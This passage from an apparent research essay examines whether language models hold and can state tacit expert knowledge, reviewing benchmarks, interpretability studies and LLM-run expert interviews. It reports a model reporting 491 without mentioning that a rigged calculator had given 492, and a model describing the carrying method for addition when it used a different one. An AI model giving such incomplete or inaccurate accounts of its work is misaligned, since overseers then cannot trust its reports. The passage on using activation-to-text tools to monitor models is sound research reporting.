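Even ten out of 14 would be far more than none out of 20, so the discarded replies are unlikely to explain the difference. However, the people may have had a hint, because they had just heard the ordinary puzzle. When it was repeated with an apocalypse added, they had reason to suspect that the apocalypse mattered. The models plainly lacked the useful skill of guessing why someone has mentioned a detail here, but that is a narrower failure than a general inability to handle new questions.

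The experiment also can't show why models improve. Collins and Thorne predict that models will solve the apocalypse version within a year or two because people will have written about it. Someone who thinks models are getting better at reasoning would predict the same thing. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to keep inventing versions that nobody had discussed. Collins did this once. He kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way in, which reveals where they are, and ChatGPT "handled this version perfectly". Collins and Thorne say it remains a puzzle how ChatGPT did so. Unless somebody had already written about that version, its success is evidence against their explanation.

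They also describe a failure caused by too much text rather than too little. They call it overshadowing, but it is unrelated to the verbal overshadowing that psychologists found in eyewitnesses. Nikhil Anand told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that someone had put a dead cat in a box with a nuclear isotope, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. GPT-4o answered 50 per cent, as if the question were about Schrödinger's cat, which starts out alive. Anand also asked how a farmer and a goat could cross a river in a boat with room for both. The model gave a complicated series of trips, apparently taken from the old puzzle in which the farmer also has a wolf and a cabbage.

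This kind of mistake matters for expert know-how because people often need an expert most when a case looks like the textbook one but differs in a single detail. A model with overshadowed knowledge would give the textbook procedure. However, these examples are from 2024 and 2025. According to OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, the 2026 model scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test that involves exploring unfamiliar environments. The older mistakes are weak evidence of how often current models make similar ones.

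### Original thought

Collins and Thorne go further and say that language models fail when asked a kind of question that people have not yet discussed in writing. They accept that models can do the literature search for a PhD, but not "the original thought element of the task".

Mathematics in 2026 is strong evidence against this. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs of points in a plane that lie exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model could not have copied the proof, because nobody had written one. OpenAI also credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

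Collins and Thorne could reply that mathematics is close to what they call hypernormal science, in which specialists agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Their example of such a science is molecular biology. They accept that machines can contribute to hypernormal science, and they say that if computers produce new knowledge in a field, that field must be close to hypernormal. Mathematicians do agree unusually well on what counts as a proof.

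But if every success by a machine shows that the field was hypernormal, no success could count against their view. They also define hypernormal work as limited only by time and resources, not by a need for creativity. The unit distance problem had been open for 80 years, and mathematicians seem to have lacked an idea rather than time. If the model simply tried more possibilities than people had time for, then a lot of what people call creative mathematics was only ever limited by time and resources.

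### Talk that nobody writes down

The mathematical results do not answer Collins and Thorne's point about unrecorded talk. Mathematicians can state an open problem completely, much of what is known about it is in print, and they can check a proof step by step. Checking proofs also lets models improve by practising, so the models depend less on what people have written. A physicist deciding whether to believe a colleague's new measurement has none of these advantages.

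Collins and Thorne return to the short lead of the TEA laser. They argue that writing always lags behind practice, because by the time someone writes down a habit like keeping the lead short, researchers have tried new things and picked up new habits that nobody has written about yet.

This seems right, so the trace claim is false if it covers everything that experts know at a given moment. But this point is about delay, not the limits of language. The delay should matter a good deal in a laboratory building a new kind of instrument, and much less in a trade whose methods have hardly changed for years, unless people in it have never bothered to write them down.

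Recording the talk would shorten the delay. Collins and Thorne think models can handle speech, or soon will, but they see two further obstacles. First, expert groups control who takes part, and a model that learned from everybody's conversations would learn from the cranks as well. Second, people learn from talk in a certain order. After 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, Collins could understand their field, but he thinks his judgement was limited because he had never had a general apprenticeship in physics. A model placed in the group would also lack that apprenticeship.

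A laboratory that recorded its own meetings could avoid the problem of cranks, because it would already have decided who could attend. The effect of the missing apprenticeship is harder to assess. A model has read far more physics than Collins, but may not have learned what a physicist learns from years of having a supervisor reject bad ideas.

### Testing research judgement

Choosing which research to pursue is a good test of the trace claim, since researchers probably learn much of this skill from supervisors and colleagues. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The proposals were for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems.

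Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety took part. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had scored them at least 2 points apart and felt strongly confident after the discussion. They also limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. A model scored a point when it chose the proposal that the confident researcher had preferred.

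| Who chose | Agreement with the confident researcher |
|---|---|
| Other researchers (estimate) | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5, with maximum reasoning | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5, with little reasoning | 48% |
| Lowest-scoring model | about 41% |
| Guessing | 50% |

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Fable 5 was therefore only narrowly better than guessing, and the other models were indistinguishable from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general tasks. Fable 5 was also the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time. This kind of research judgement doesn't seem to come automatically with greater general ability.

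Collins and Thorne would expect this, but missing knowledge is only one possible reason for the low scores. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. To score 60 per cent overall, it must have got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. Guessing would have done much better, so the model was probably applying a consistent but wrong standard. The researchers scored proposals using a rubric, a set of written criteria that included an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. Models were given the rubric too, but often chose the proposal that gave the better answer. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on these pairs. At least some of the failure therefore came from not following a written instruction, which has little to do with tacit knowledge.

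The researchers also had no settled, shared judgement for the models to learn. Before the discussions, they agreed on only 53 per cent of pairs of proposals that answered the same question. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 per cent among strongly confident judgements, and requiring a 2-point gap raised it further. The 77 per cent therefore applies to pairs selected partly because people were likely to agree on them. It is also an estimate, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where one had, agreement was 83 per cent.

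Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 23 per cent of cases, researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, and in 21 per cent they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. In 17 per cent, one of them had misread the proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and that the models could not search the web. The schedule, which allowed 150 minutes for 15 proposals, supports the point about timing. A preference formed in ten minutes may not be the judgement a researcher would act on, and nobody carried out the research to see which proposals were better.

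Models did not reliably learn the researchers' judgement from examples. When given some of the researchers' earlier preferences, a few models did better and others did not. The models' explanations suggested that they often looked for simple patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A closer test of Collins and Thorne's argument would be to give models the transcripts of the discussions and see whether they then judge new proposals better.

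*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 in four research areas and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with work researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. Because a proposal that nobody pursued might still be good, experts also judged the unmatched proposals without knowing where they came from. They thought the models' proposals were less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched human papers. That comparison probably favours the humans, because somebody had already made the published research work. But the result is consistent with *SoundnessBench* (2026), which found that models were persistently too optimistic about whether the methods in machine-learning proposals were sound.

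Language models are better at designing a study than at choosing its question. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Researchers explain study design at length in textbooks and methods sections, but they write much less about why they rejected other questions before settling on one.

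## Whether a model can state the skills it has learned

A model that designs good studies must have learned something about how to design them, but it may not be able to describe what it learned. Human experts often misreport how they work, and language models could too. If they do, anyone who wants the skill in writing will need a way to extract it from the network other than asking the model.

### Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge

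In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies worked out what it would take for a neural network to have tacit knowledge of a rule. He wanted a definition that required less than explicit knowledge of the rule but more than conformity to it. An expert system has explicit knowledge of a rule because it contains the rule and looks it up. A system conforms to a rule if its answers match the rule, whatever happens inside the system.

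If a model's answers fit a rule, that is weak evidence that the model has learned that rule. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. Its answers may fit a rule about pointed and floppy ears and a rule about slit and round pupils equally well. The philosopher W. V. Quine had raised the same problem about grammar, since many sets of rules can describe what speakers do.

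For Davies, a network has tacit knowledge of a rule when something inside it does the rule's work without stating it. This differs from the ordinary sense of tacit knowledge, because it leaves open whether the network could also state the rule. He set three conditions, which Budding explains using a network that has to say whether a tourist attraction is in Paris or Berlin:

- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs must stand for something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
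- Causal systematicity: a single internal component must handle every question about the Eiffel Tower, however someone words it. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would fail this condition even if all its answers were right.
- Syntactic structure: the inputs about the Eiffel Tower must share some property that the network can detect and that sends them all to that component.

Davies thought neural networks failed the condition of syntactic structure. They represent a word as a pattern of numbers spread over many units, and the pattern changes with context, so "coffee" has one pattern in "drinking coffee" and another in "a cup of coffee". Without a property common to both patterns, nothing ensures that the same component processes them.

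Budding replies that Davies asked for too much. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that inputs don't have to share an identical property if they are close enough for the same component to handle them. This seems right, though she may not need to concede that the inputs differ when they are single words. The first layer of a typical language model gives "coffee" the same list in both phrases, and differences appear only in later layers. Closeness matters more for paraphrases that have few words in common.

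Her evidence for causal systematicity comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 edited the weights of an early language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change mostly carried over to other wordings and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as one would expect if one component handled all questions about the tower. After a similar edit moved the tower to Berlin, the model's walking directions to it went past the Brandenburg Gate.

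Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits also changed other facts or failed to generalise, and another group later found that editing other layers worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model stores a fact. The example also has little to do with skill. Any language model can state that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so here the model has both kinds of knowledge. Arithmetic is a better test because the method a model describes can differ from the one it uses.

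### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds two numbers without writing out any steps. Before producing each word, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers broke these down into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, and worked out which features influenced which others.

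For 36 + 59, researchers found two parallel paths in the model. One estimated the sum as near 92 by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60". The other worked out only the last digit, but exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method schools teach, saying it "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1", and then added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features.

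The mismatch makes sense because the model learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, nearly all of which presumably describe carrying. Training also made it better at getting sums right, but did not require its method to match its explanation. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects made a similar mistake when they gave a plausible reason for a choice instead of the real one.

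The last-digit component also fits Davies's idea better than the Eiffel Tower example does. The same component was active in a table of astronomical measurements and in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 belongs to 1995, which is 1959 plus 36, so the model again had to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When the researchers replaced the component with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. So one component does the same job in very different texts, and the model did not mention it when asked how it adds.

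This result comes from asking one question of one model that is now old, and the tracing method picks up only part of the computation. The result also applies only to addition without written steps. If a model writes out the carrying before it answers, it can use those steps, and its account of how it added may then be accurate.

The model's explanation still describes a good way to add, and a child would learn more from it than from an accurate description of the two paths. But it would mislead someone trying to predict the model's mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85, whereas the model would probably have answered 105 if its rough estimate had been too high, at 101.

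### Asking a model what it weighs

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a habit, such as making risky choices, without naming it. When asked about themselves, the models tended to describe the habit accurately. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites another of their examples, a model trained on insecure computer code that could state "The code I write is insecure". The model can't have copied this from its new training data, which contained only the code. But the statement would tell a programmer very little about where to find the flaws.

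Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models for something more precise. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of a particular kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. Each character's options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for flats, and the researchers gave each character a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The character preferred the option whose attributes, multiplied by their weights, had the higher total.

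Suppose Macbeth's weights are +60 for ceiling height and −30 for floor area, each attribute is scaled from 0 to 1, and the other attributes are equal. A flat with 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.8 for floor area scores 54 − 24 = 30. A flat with 0.5 for ceiling height and 0.1 for floor area scores 30 − 3 = 27, so Macbeth chooses the first flat even though he prefers less floor area.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers fitted an equation to those choices to find the weights it was using, much as policy capturing does with human experts. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. It couldn't look back at its choices, and because the weights were random, it couldn't guess them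 from common sense.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models further to report their weights, showing them the correct weights for half of the characters and testing them on the other half. In a last experiment they used 100 new characters without training the models on those characters' preferences, so the models had to infer, for example, what Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal.

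| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the researchers set and weights the model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and weights reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights used and reports from the original, untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Untrained preferences: weights used and weights reported | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

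The original models' reports barely correlated with the weights the trained models used, so the trained models can't have been relying on general knowledge about what people like. Before the extra training, the models reported their weights about as accurately as the people who chose between films in Morris and colleagues' study. Afterwards, they came close to those who chose between homes. The comparison is rough because nobody trained the people to report their weights.

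With a correlation of 0.54, the reported weight would have the wrong sign for about one attribute in three, if the weights and the reports both followed a bell curve centred on zero. With a correlation of 0.74, it would be wrong for about one in four. A written guide that listed low ceilings as Macbeth's preference when he wanted high ones would be worse than no guide.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to make certain choices may also have made it likely to describe those choices correctly without introspection. That wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted accurate weights, but it would make it harder to predict when the weights would be accurate. The attributes were also already expressed in words, as in Morris and colleagues' study.

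*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the smallest possible LoRA adapter, a standard type of add-on, was enough to make a model describe a trained habit. Adding one fixed vector to the model's activations reproduced nearly all of the adapter's effect. The self-descriptions also depended on the subject, with separate internal representations for different tasks. This gives further reason for doubt, because a model's accurate report of how it chooses flats may not show how well it can describe reading an X-ray. Most skills are also much more complex than a habit that one vector can produce.

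### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, can't describe its skill because it outputs moves instead of sentences. It learned by playing against itself, without human games. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to teach people some of what AlphaZero learned.

The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's activations that might correspond to chess concepts. They kept a concept only if another AI program could learn it from examples and a comparison of AlphaZero's games with human games suggested it was new to people. They then chose positions that illustrated each concept and gave them to four of the world's top grandmasters to study. All four did better afterwards than before.

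The study had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with unfamiliar positions. The researchers also looked only for fairly simple patterns and gave the players a fixed amount of time. But the result suggests that people can learn part of a machine's skill without anyone putting it into words, much as the customer-support agents learned from suggested replies.

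Being grandmasters probably helped the students. They already knew a normal move for each position, so they could see where AlphaZero's choice was strange and think about why. A beginner would find most of a grandmaster's moves strange too. For beginners, even a written explanation that described the concept badly might be more useful than a well-chosen position.

### Turning internal activity into text

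Researchers can also try to translate a model's activations into words instead of asking the model about them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic did this with two copies of the model they were studying. One copy describes the activations from a single point in a text. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that let the second reconstruct the activations accurately.

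This is a clever way to test the read-back claim, because nobody needs to know the right description in advance. If the second copy can rebuild the activations from the words alone, the words must contain most of what was in them. The researchers score the result with

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (variance of the activations)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and a score of 1 is perfect. If the variance is 1 and the average squared error is 0.3, the score is 0.7. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. The text therefore lost 20 to 40 per cent of the variance, but this doesn't measure how important the lost information was, because a small part of the variance could determine the model's answer.

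The two copies could have invented a private code that only looked like English. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. When they added it strongly enough, the model ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" instead about half the time. This suggests that the description had captured something the model was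 using.

In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and had relied on that figure, and a separate tracing method supported this. Someone who read only the model's answer would have assumed that the number came from the calculator.

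The descriptions also contain many false claims. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several points in the text. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking anything important by another method.

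That is a serious weakness for extracting know-how, which is often in the details. A description as general as "the wiring matters" would not have helped anyone build a TEA laser. The method also describes what a model is computing at one point in one text, whereas a skill covers many cases. To get a rule for diagnosing rashes, somebody would have to collect descriptions from many diagnoses and work out what they had in common. In that respect, the descriptions are more like transcripts of an expert thinking aloud than a manual.

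Other tools produce less text but may be easier to check. In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey reported an improved method for reading the concepts a model holds partway through a computation. The method outputs these concepts as single words or pieces of words. It found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. The researchers ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

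In December, Jack Lindsey, who leads Anthropic's work in this area, explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that the team has moved from trying to understand networks completely to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text to help monitor its models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence against misbehaviour. The need for these tools is growing because newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example.

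### Checking a model's account of its skill

A model's written account of a skill is best treated as a guess until someone tests it. The same is true of an expert's account, but a model is much easier to test. Suppose a bank has trained a model on its past loan decisions, and the model writes that it gives income twice as much weight as existing debt. The bank can run a thousand invented applications through the model overnight, changing only income in some and only debt in others, and compare the results with that claim. No loan officer would agree to review that many applications, and one who did would get tired and start to remember earlier cases, which would affect the results.

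How accurate the account must be depends on what the bank wants it for. If a rejected applicant asks for the reason, the account has to describe how the model made the decision, and a plausible textbook reason would be a false answer. If the bank wants a guide for new staff, it matters more whether following it leads to good decisions. The guide could be useful even if the model works differently, as with carrying the one.

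Testing is harder for skills that don't reduce to a few weights, such as editing an essay. One option is to give the written account to a second model without the special training and see how much closer its work gets to the first model's. If its work gets much closer, the account must contain something useful. If it doesn't, the account may be wrong, or the second model may be unable to use a correct one. Including unusual cases would help, because a textbook account is likely to match the first model's behaviour on ordinary ones.

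## Language models as interviewers of experts

A language model can also interview experts. Cognitive task analysis takes analysts so long that organisations can afford it for only a few tasks. If a model did some of the interviewing, they might be able to afford to question, say, every technician who is about to retire.

### How an interviewing system works

An interviewing system starts with some information about the subject, such as a manual, a table of data or a few lines in the prompt. It compares this with what it needs to find out and asks about something missing. Each answer goes into the prompt for the next question, so the model can follow up on it. At the end, the model writes a summary, which the expert should read and correct.

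*Data Therapist* (Shin, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for experts whose data outsiders find hard to understand. For example, an accountant may know why one month's figures look odd, although nothing in the table explains it. The expert uploads the table, and a model reads it and writes 30 questions. The screen shows ten questions at a time. At first, half of them come from the model and half from a standard list for documenting data, with questions such as why it was collected and who maintains it. The expert can answer a question, delete it, or write a note about any part of the table. After each answer or note, the model writes five more related questions.

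To decide which of the model's questions to show next, the system gives each one a score:

originality + recency + importance

Each question gets a score from 1 to 5 for originality, recency and importance. A question is more original the less it resembles those the expert has already answered. Recency starts at 5 and falls by 1 whenever the expert adds a note, but never below 1. The model rates importance by how much the question would clarify the data and whether it might bring out something new.

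Suppose a new question has 3 for originality and 4 for importance, so it starts at 3 + 5 + 4 = 12. If the expert then writes two notes about something else, the question's score falls to 10, and a newer question with a score of 11 overtakes it. This keeps the interview close to what the expert is currently thinking about, but an important question can drop down the list just because the expert changed the subject.

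The system can easily find gaps in its coverage of the standard list by counting the unanswered questions under each heading, and then choose a question from the heading with the most. It is much harder to tell which parts of the expert's own know-how are still missing, because nobody has a list of what that know-how contains.

The system also checks whether each answer addresses the question and whether it contradicts an earlier note. In one example, the model's question was how the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had affected Argentina's position in a dataset over the years. The expert replied that the IMF generally makes the government bring about mass layoffs. The system rejected this answer because it didn't mention Argentina's position in the dataset. The expert then wrote that the IMF had influenced Argentina's position by demanding austerity in return for financial help, and the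 system accepted that answer.

The accepted answer repeats the question's wording but still doesn't say whether Argentina moved up or down, or why layoffs would have that effect. The system's feedback mentions "collective fury", presumably from a fuller version of the first answer. That may well have been the missing explanation, but the accepted answer leaves it out.

In Data Therapist, the model checks the expert, whereas in cognitive task analysis the expert corrects the analyst's list. The expert's correction seems more important when the aim is to record what the expert knows.

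### Comparisons with human interviewers

Shin and colleagues tested Data Therapist with two experts in each of four fields. In each field, one expert used the system for 45 minutes. The other typed notes into a spreadsheet while a human interviewer watched, stepping in when the expert got stuck or stopped for more than 20 seconds. The experts later rated the notes from both sessions from 1 to 5 for how informative they were.

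| Notes | Accounting | Molecular biology | Political science | Computer security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted by the human interviewer | 3.63 | 3.70 | 3.82 | 3.80 | 3.74 |
| Unprompted, with the human interviewer | 3.59 | 3.55 | 3.20 | 3.55 | 3.47 |
| Answers to the model's questions | 2.54 | 3.42 | 2.75 | 3.72 | 3.11 |
| Answers to the standard list | 1.00 | 2.56 | 1.90 | 3.40 | 2.22 |
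| Unprompted, using Data Therapist | 3.36 | 4.00 | 2.77 | 4.31 | 3.61 |

Comparing the 3.74 with the 3.11 is risky because different experts wrote the notes, so it is safer to compare each expert's prompted and unprompted notes. In all four fields, experts prompted by the human interviewer wrote better notes than they did unprompted, while experts questioned by the model wrote worse ones. Some of the differences were tiny, though, and each cell of the table had only one expert.

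The rating scale makes the result harder to interpret. It ran from 1, for common knowledge even among laypeople, to 5, for information that only a small group of specialists would know. Basic facts therefore score low, though a newcomer may need them most.

The human interviewer tended to ask what unfamiliar terms meant, while the model more often asked for high-level analysis and sometimes didn't ask about important variables that a lay reader wouldn't understand. Shin and colleagues conclude that models have trouble judging how much a lay audience knows.

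One likely reason is that the model could already interpret the terms. Human outsiders notice a gap because they get confused, but a model trained on a great deal of genetics text will rarely need a column name explained. MYCIN's engineers found that knowing little about medicine made the early interviews difficult, but in this study the interviewer's ignorance seems to have been useful.

In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) studied a different kind of interview, in which an analyst asks customers what new software should do. They ran 33 interviews with a chatbot built on GPT-4o as the analyst. Students played the customer after reading a description of either a hair and nail salon or a company with three ski resorts. About half of the interviews used a three-sentence prompt, and the rest used a long prompt with detailed interviewing guidelines.

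The chatbot made about as many mistakes as human interviewers, according to ratings from the participants. The human interviewers were also students, who had conducted 18 interviews in an earlier study after some training, so the result doesn't show how the chatbot compares with an experienced analyst.

With the short prompt, the chatbot fully recovered 61 per cent of the requirements in the descriptions and partly recovered another 13 per cent. Korn and colleagues give no such figure for the human interviewers. They checked only the chatbot's summaries, so a requirement that came up in the conversation but not in the summary would have counted as missing.

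The long prompt made the interviews follow good practice more closely, with fewer overlong questions and more reliable summaries, but it didn't help them recover more requirements.

Korn and colleagues also tried to teach the skill by example, training an older model on 50 transcripts of student interviews. It did worse than GPT-4o did with either prompt, and sometimes strayed from the interview's purpose. Training on only the ten best transcripts worked better than training on all 50. The poor results may be due more to the students' interviews and the older model than to learning from examples.

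Later work has moved towards giving the model more structure. *ReqElicitGym* (2026), which tests how well models conduct these interviews, found their competence limited and uneven. It recommends giving them an explicit list of the kinds of requirement to cover. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) proposes a system in which such a list determines what to ask about and the model only words the question. This should stop the model from skipping a whole topic, though it won't help with a topic that isn't on the list.

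*Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models*, which van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach submitted to the *Semantic Web* journal, compares interviews with human experts to interviews in which ChatGPT answered the questions in place of an expert. The researchers call the latter "AI-led interviews", but the study does not compare human and AI interviewers. They report that the interviews with ChatGPT took less time and were better structured. They then had people or ChatGPT turn each interview into an ontology, a formal map of the concepts in a subject and how they relate. The ontologies that people built captured more information, so the researchers recommend interviewing the model and having a person build the ontology.

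The study's subject was the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, which people have written about extensively, so a model should know it well. A model couldn't replace a technician whose knowledge nobody has written down. The study also had only two human experts, and the journal rejected it. One reviewer, Valentina Anita Carriero, suggested two experiments that would have been more useful: using the model as the interviewer, and having an expert correct the model's answers to see whether that was quicker than starting from scratch.

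### Simulated employees

The students in Korn and colleagues' study had just read the answers, so the chatbot was recovering a text that already existed. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues simulated the interviewees as well.

In one study's 864 simulations of a company, a language model tried to write a description of a data table by questioning employees, who were also language models. For each simulation, a model first wrote out everything there was to know about the table's columns. One employee knew all of it, and the facts then spread through the company like an infection, so that most employees knew only some of them or none.

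The interviewer began with someone at the bottom of the hierarchy. After each answer it revised its description, scored it out of 10, listed what was missing and decided whether to continue with that person or try another. If an employee mentioned a colleague who might know more, it went to that colleague next. It reached the employee who knew everything in only about 30 per cent of the simulations, but could often write a good description anyway.

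Zuin and colleagues report that the interviewer recovered the full knowledge in 94.9 per cent of simulations, meaning that the final description mentioned every column. But the interviewer had the column names from the start, so it could have passed just by including them all. The final descriptions scored an average of 0.17 for how closely their wording matched the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. This score probably understates their quality, because a model rated their faithfulness at an average of 4.37 out of 5.

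Despite the paper's title, the simulations don't test whether a model can draw out tacit knowledge. A model had already put every fact into words before the first question, and each simulated employee had its share of the facts in its prompt. Real employees forget things, fail to realise that something matters, and sometimes have reasons to keep what they know to themselves. The search for the right person to ask may carry over to real workplaces, and it is a real problem in a large company. Zuin and colleagues were starting to try the system on employees at Kunumi, the Brazilian company where they work.

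### What a one-hour interview missed

Su, Liu and Hu (2026) ran a stricter test with real people in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*. A model interviewed each person for about an hour, and the researchers then checked whether the transcript helped another model predict that person's decisions.

Forty-six adults took part, most of them in their twenties. The interviewer asked ten main questions about subjects such as their fears, relationships and how they cope with stress. It then asked three to five follow-up questions based on their answers, and wrote a summary. Afterwards, each person answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, such as what to do about a friend who keeps cancelling plans.

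GPT-5 then predicted each person's answers using different parts of the interview. For comparison, Su and colleagues had it answer as an ordinary person would, with no information about the participant. As a second comparison, they predicted, without a model, that each person would give the most common answer among the other participants.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.400 |
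| Ten main questions and answers | 0.395 |
| Interviewer's summary | 0.388 |
| No information about the person | 0.392 |
| Most common answer among the others | 0.407 |

With the full transcript, GPT-5 answered on average the equivalent of 10 out of 25 questions correctly, compared with 9.8 when it had no information about the person. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.4 to +4.1 percentage points, so the transcript may have helped slightly, but a large benefit is unlikely.

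Adapting the questions to the person didn't help either. Twenty-six participants also answered four fixed follow-up questions, which were the same for everyone. Predictions scored 0.402 using the main questions plus the adaptive follow-ups, and 0.394 using the main questions plus the fixed ones, a difference well within chance. The comparison isn't perfect, because people answered the fixed questions after the dilemmas and wrote somewhat less. But the small difference is notable because the ability to adapt is the main advantage a model has over a questionnaire.

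A wrong prediction could be the interview's fault or the predictor's. To find out which, Su and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit all 453 wrong predictions on the 17 multiple-choice questions. It saw the transcript, the person's real answer, and GPT-5's prediction and reasoning, and then worked through up to three questions:

1. Does the transcript contain anything that would help a careful reader to distinguish the person's choice from the other options? If not, the error is an elicitation gap.
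2. If it does, did GPT-5 quote that evidence? If not, the error is a retrieval failure.
3. If GPT-5 did quote relevant evidence, did it rely on one passage when it needed to combine several from different parts of the interview? If so, the error is an integration failure. If it had a suitable passage and drew the wrong conclusion, the error is a reasoning failure.

| Type of error | Number | Share |
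|---|---|---|
| Elicitation gap | 385 | 85.0% |
| Retrieval failure | 17 | 3.8% |
| Integration failure | 20 | 4.4% |
| Reasoning failure | 31 | 6.8% |

A better predictor could fix the last three types of error but not the first. By this count, even a predictor that read the transcripts perfectly would have avoided only 68 of the 453 errors.

However, Claude knew which predictions were correct when it audited the transcripts, and hindsight may have led it to read in evidence that wasn't there. It found useful evidence for 63 per cent of a sample of correct predictions but only 15 per cent of the wrong ones.

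Su and colleagues ran a second, blind audit. For each of the 782 combinations of a person and a multiple-choice question, they gave Claude only the transcript and the question, and had it assess whether the transcript contained relevant evidence, how strong that evidence was and which option it favoured. Claude found some evidence in 52 per cent of cases, but it found explicit statements about the kind of situation in the question in only nine cases. GPT-5 was hardly more accurate when Claude had found evidence (43 per cent) than when it hadn't (41 per cent).

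Where Claude found evidence in the transcript, the option it favoured was the person's real choice only 35 per cent of the time. Predicting the most common answer among the other participants, without using the transcript, would have been right in 48 per cent of the same cases.

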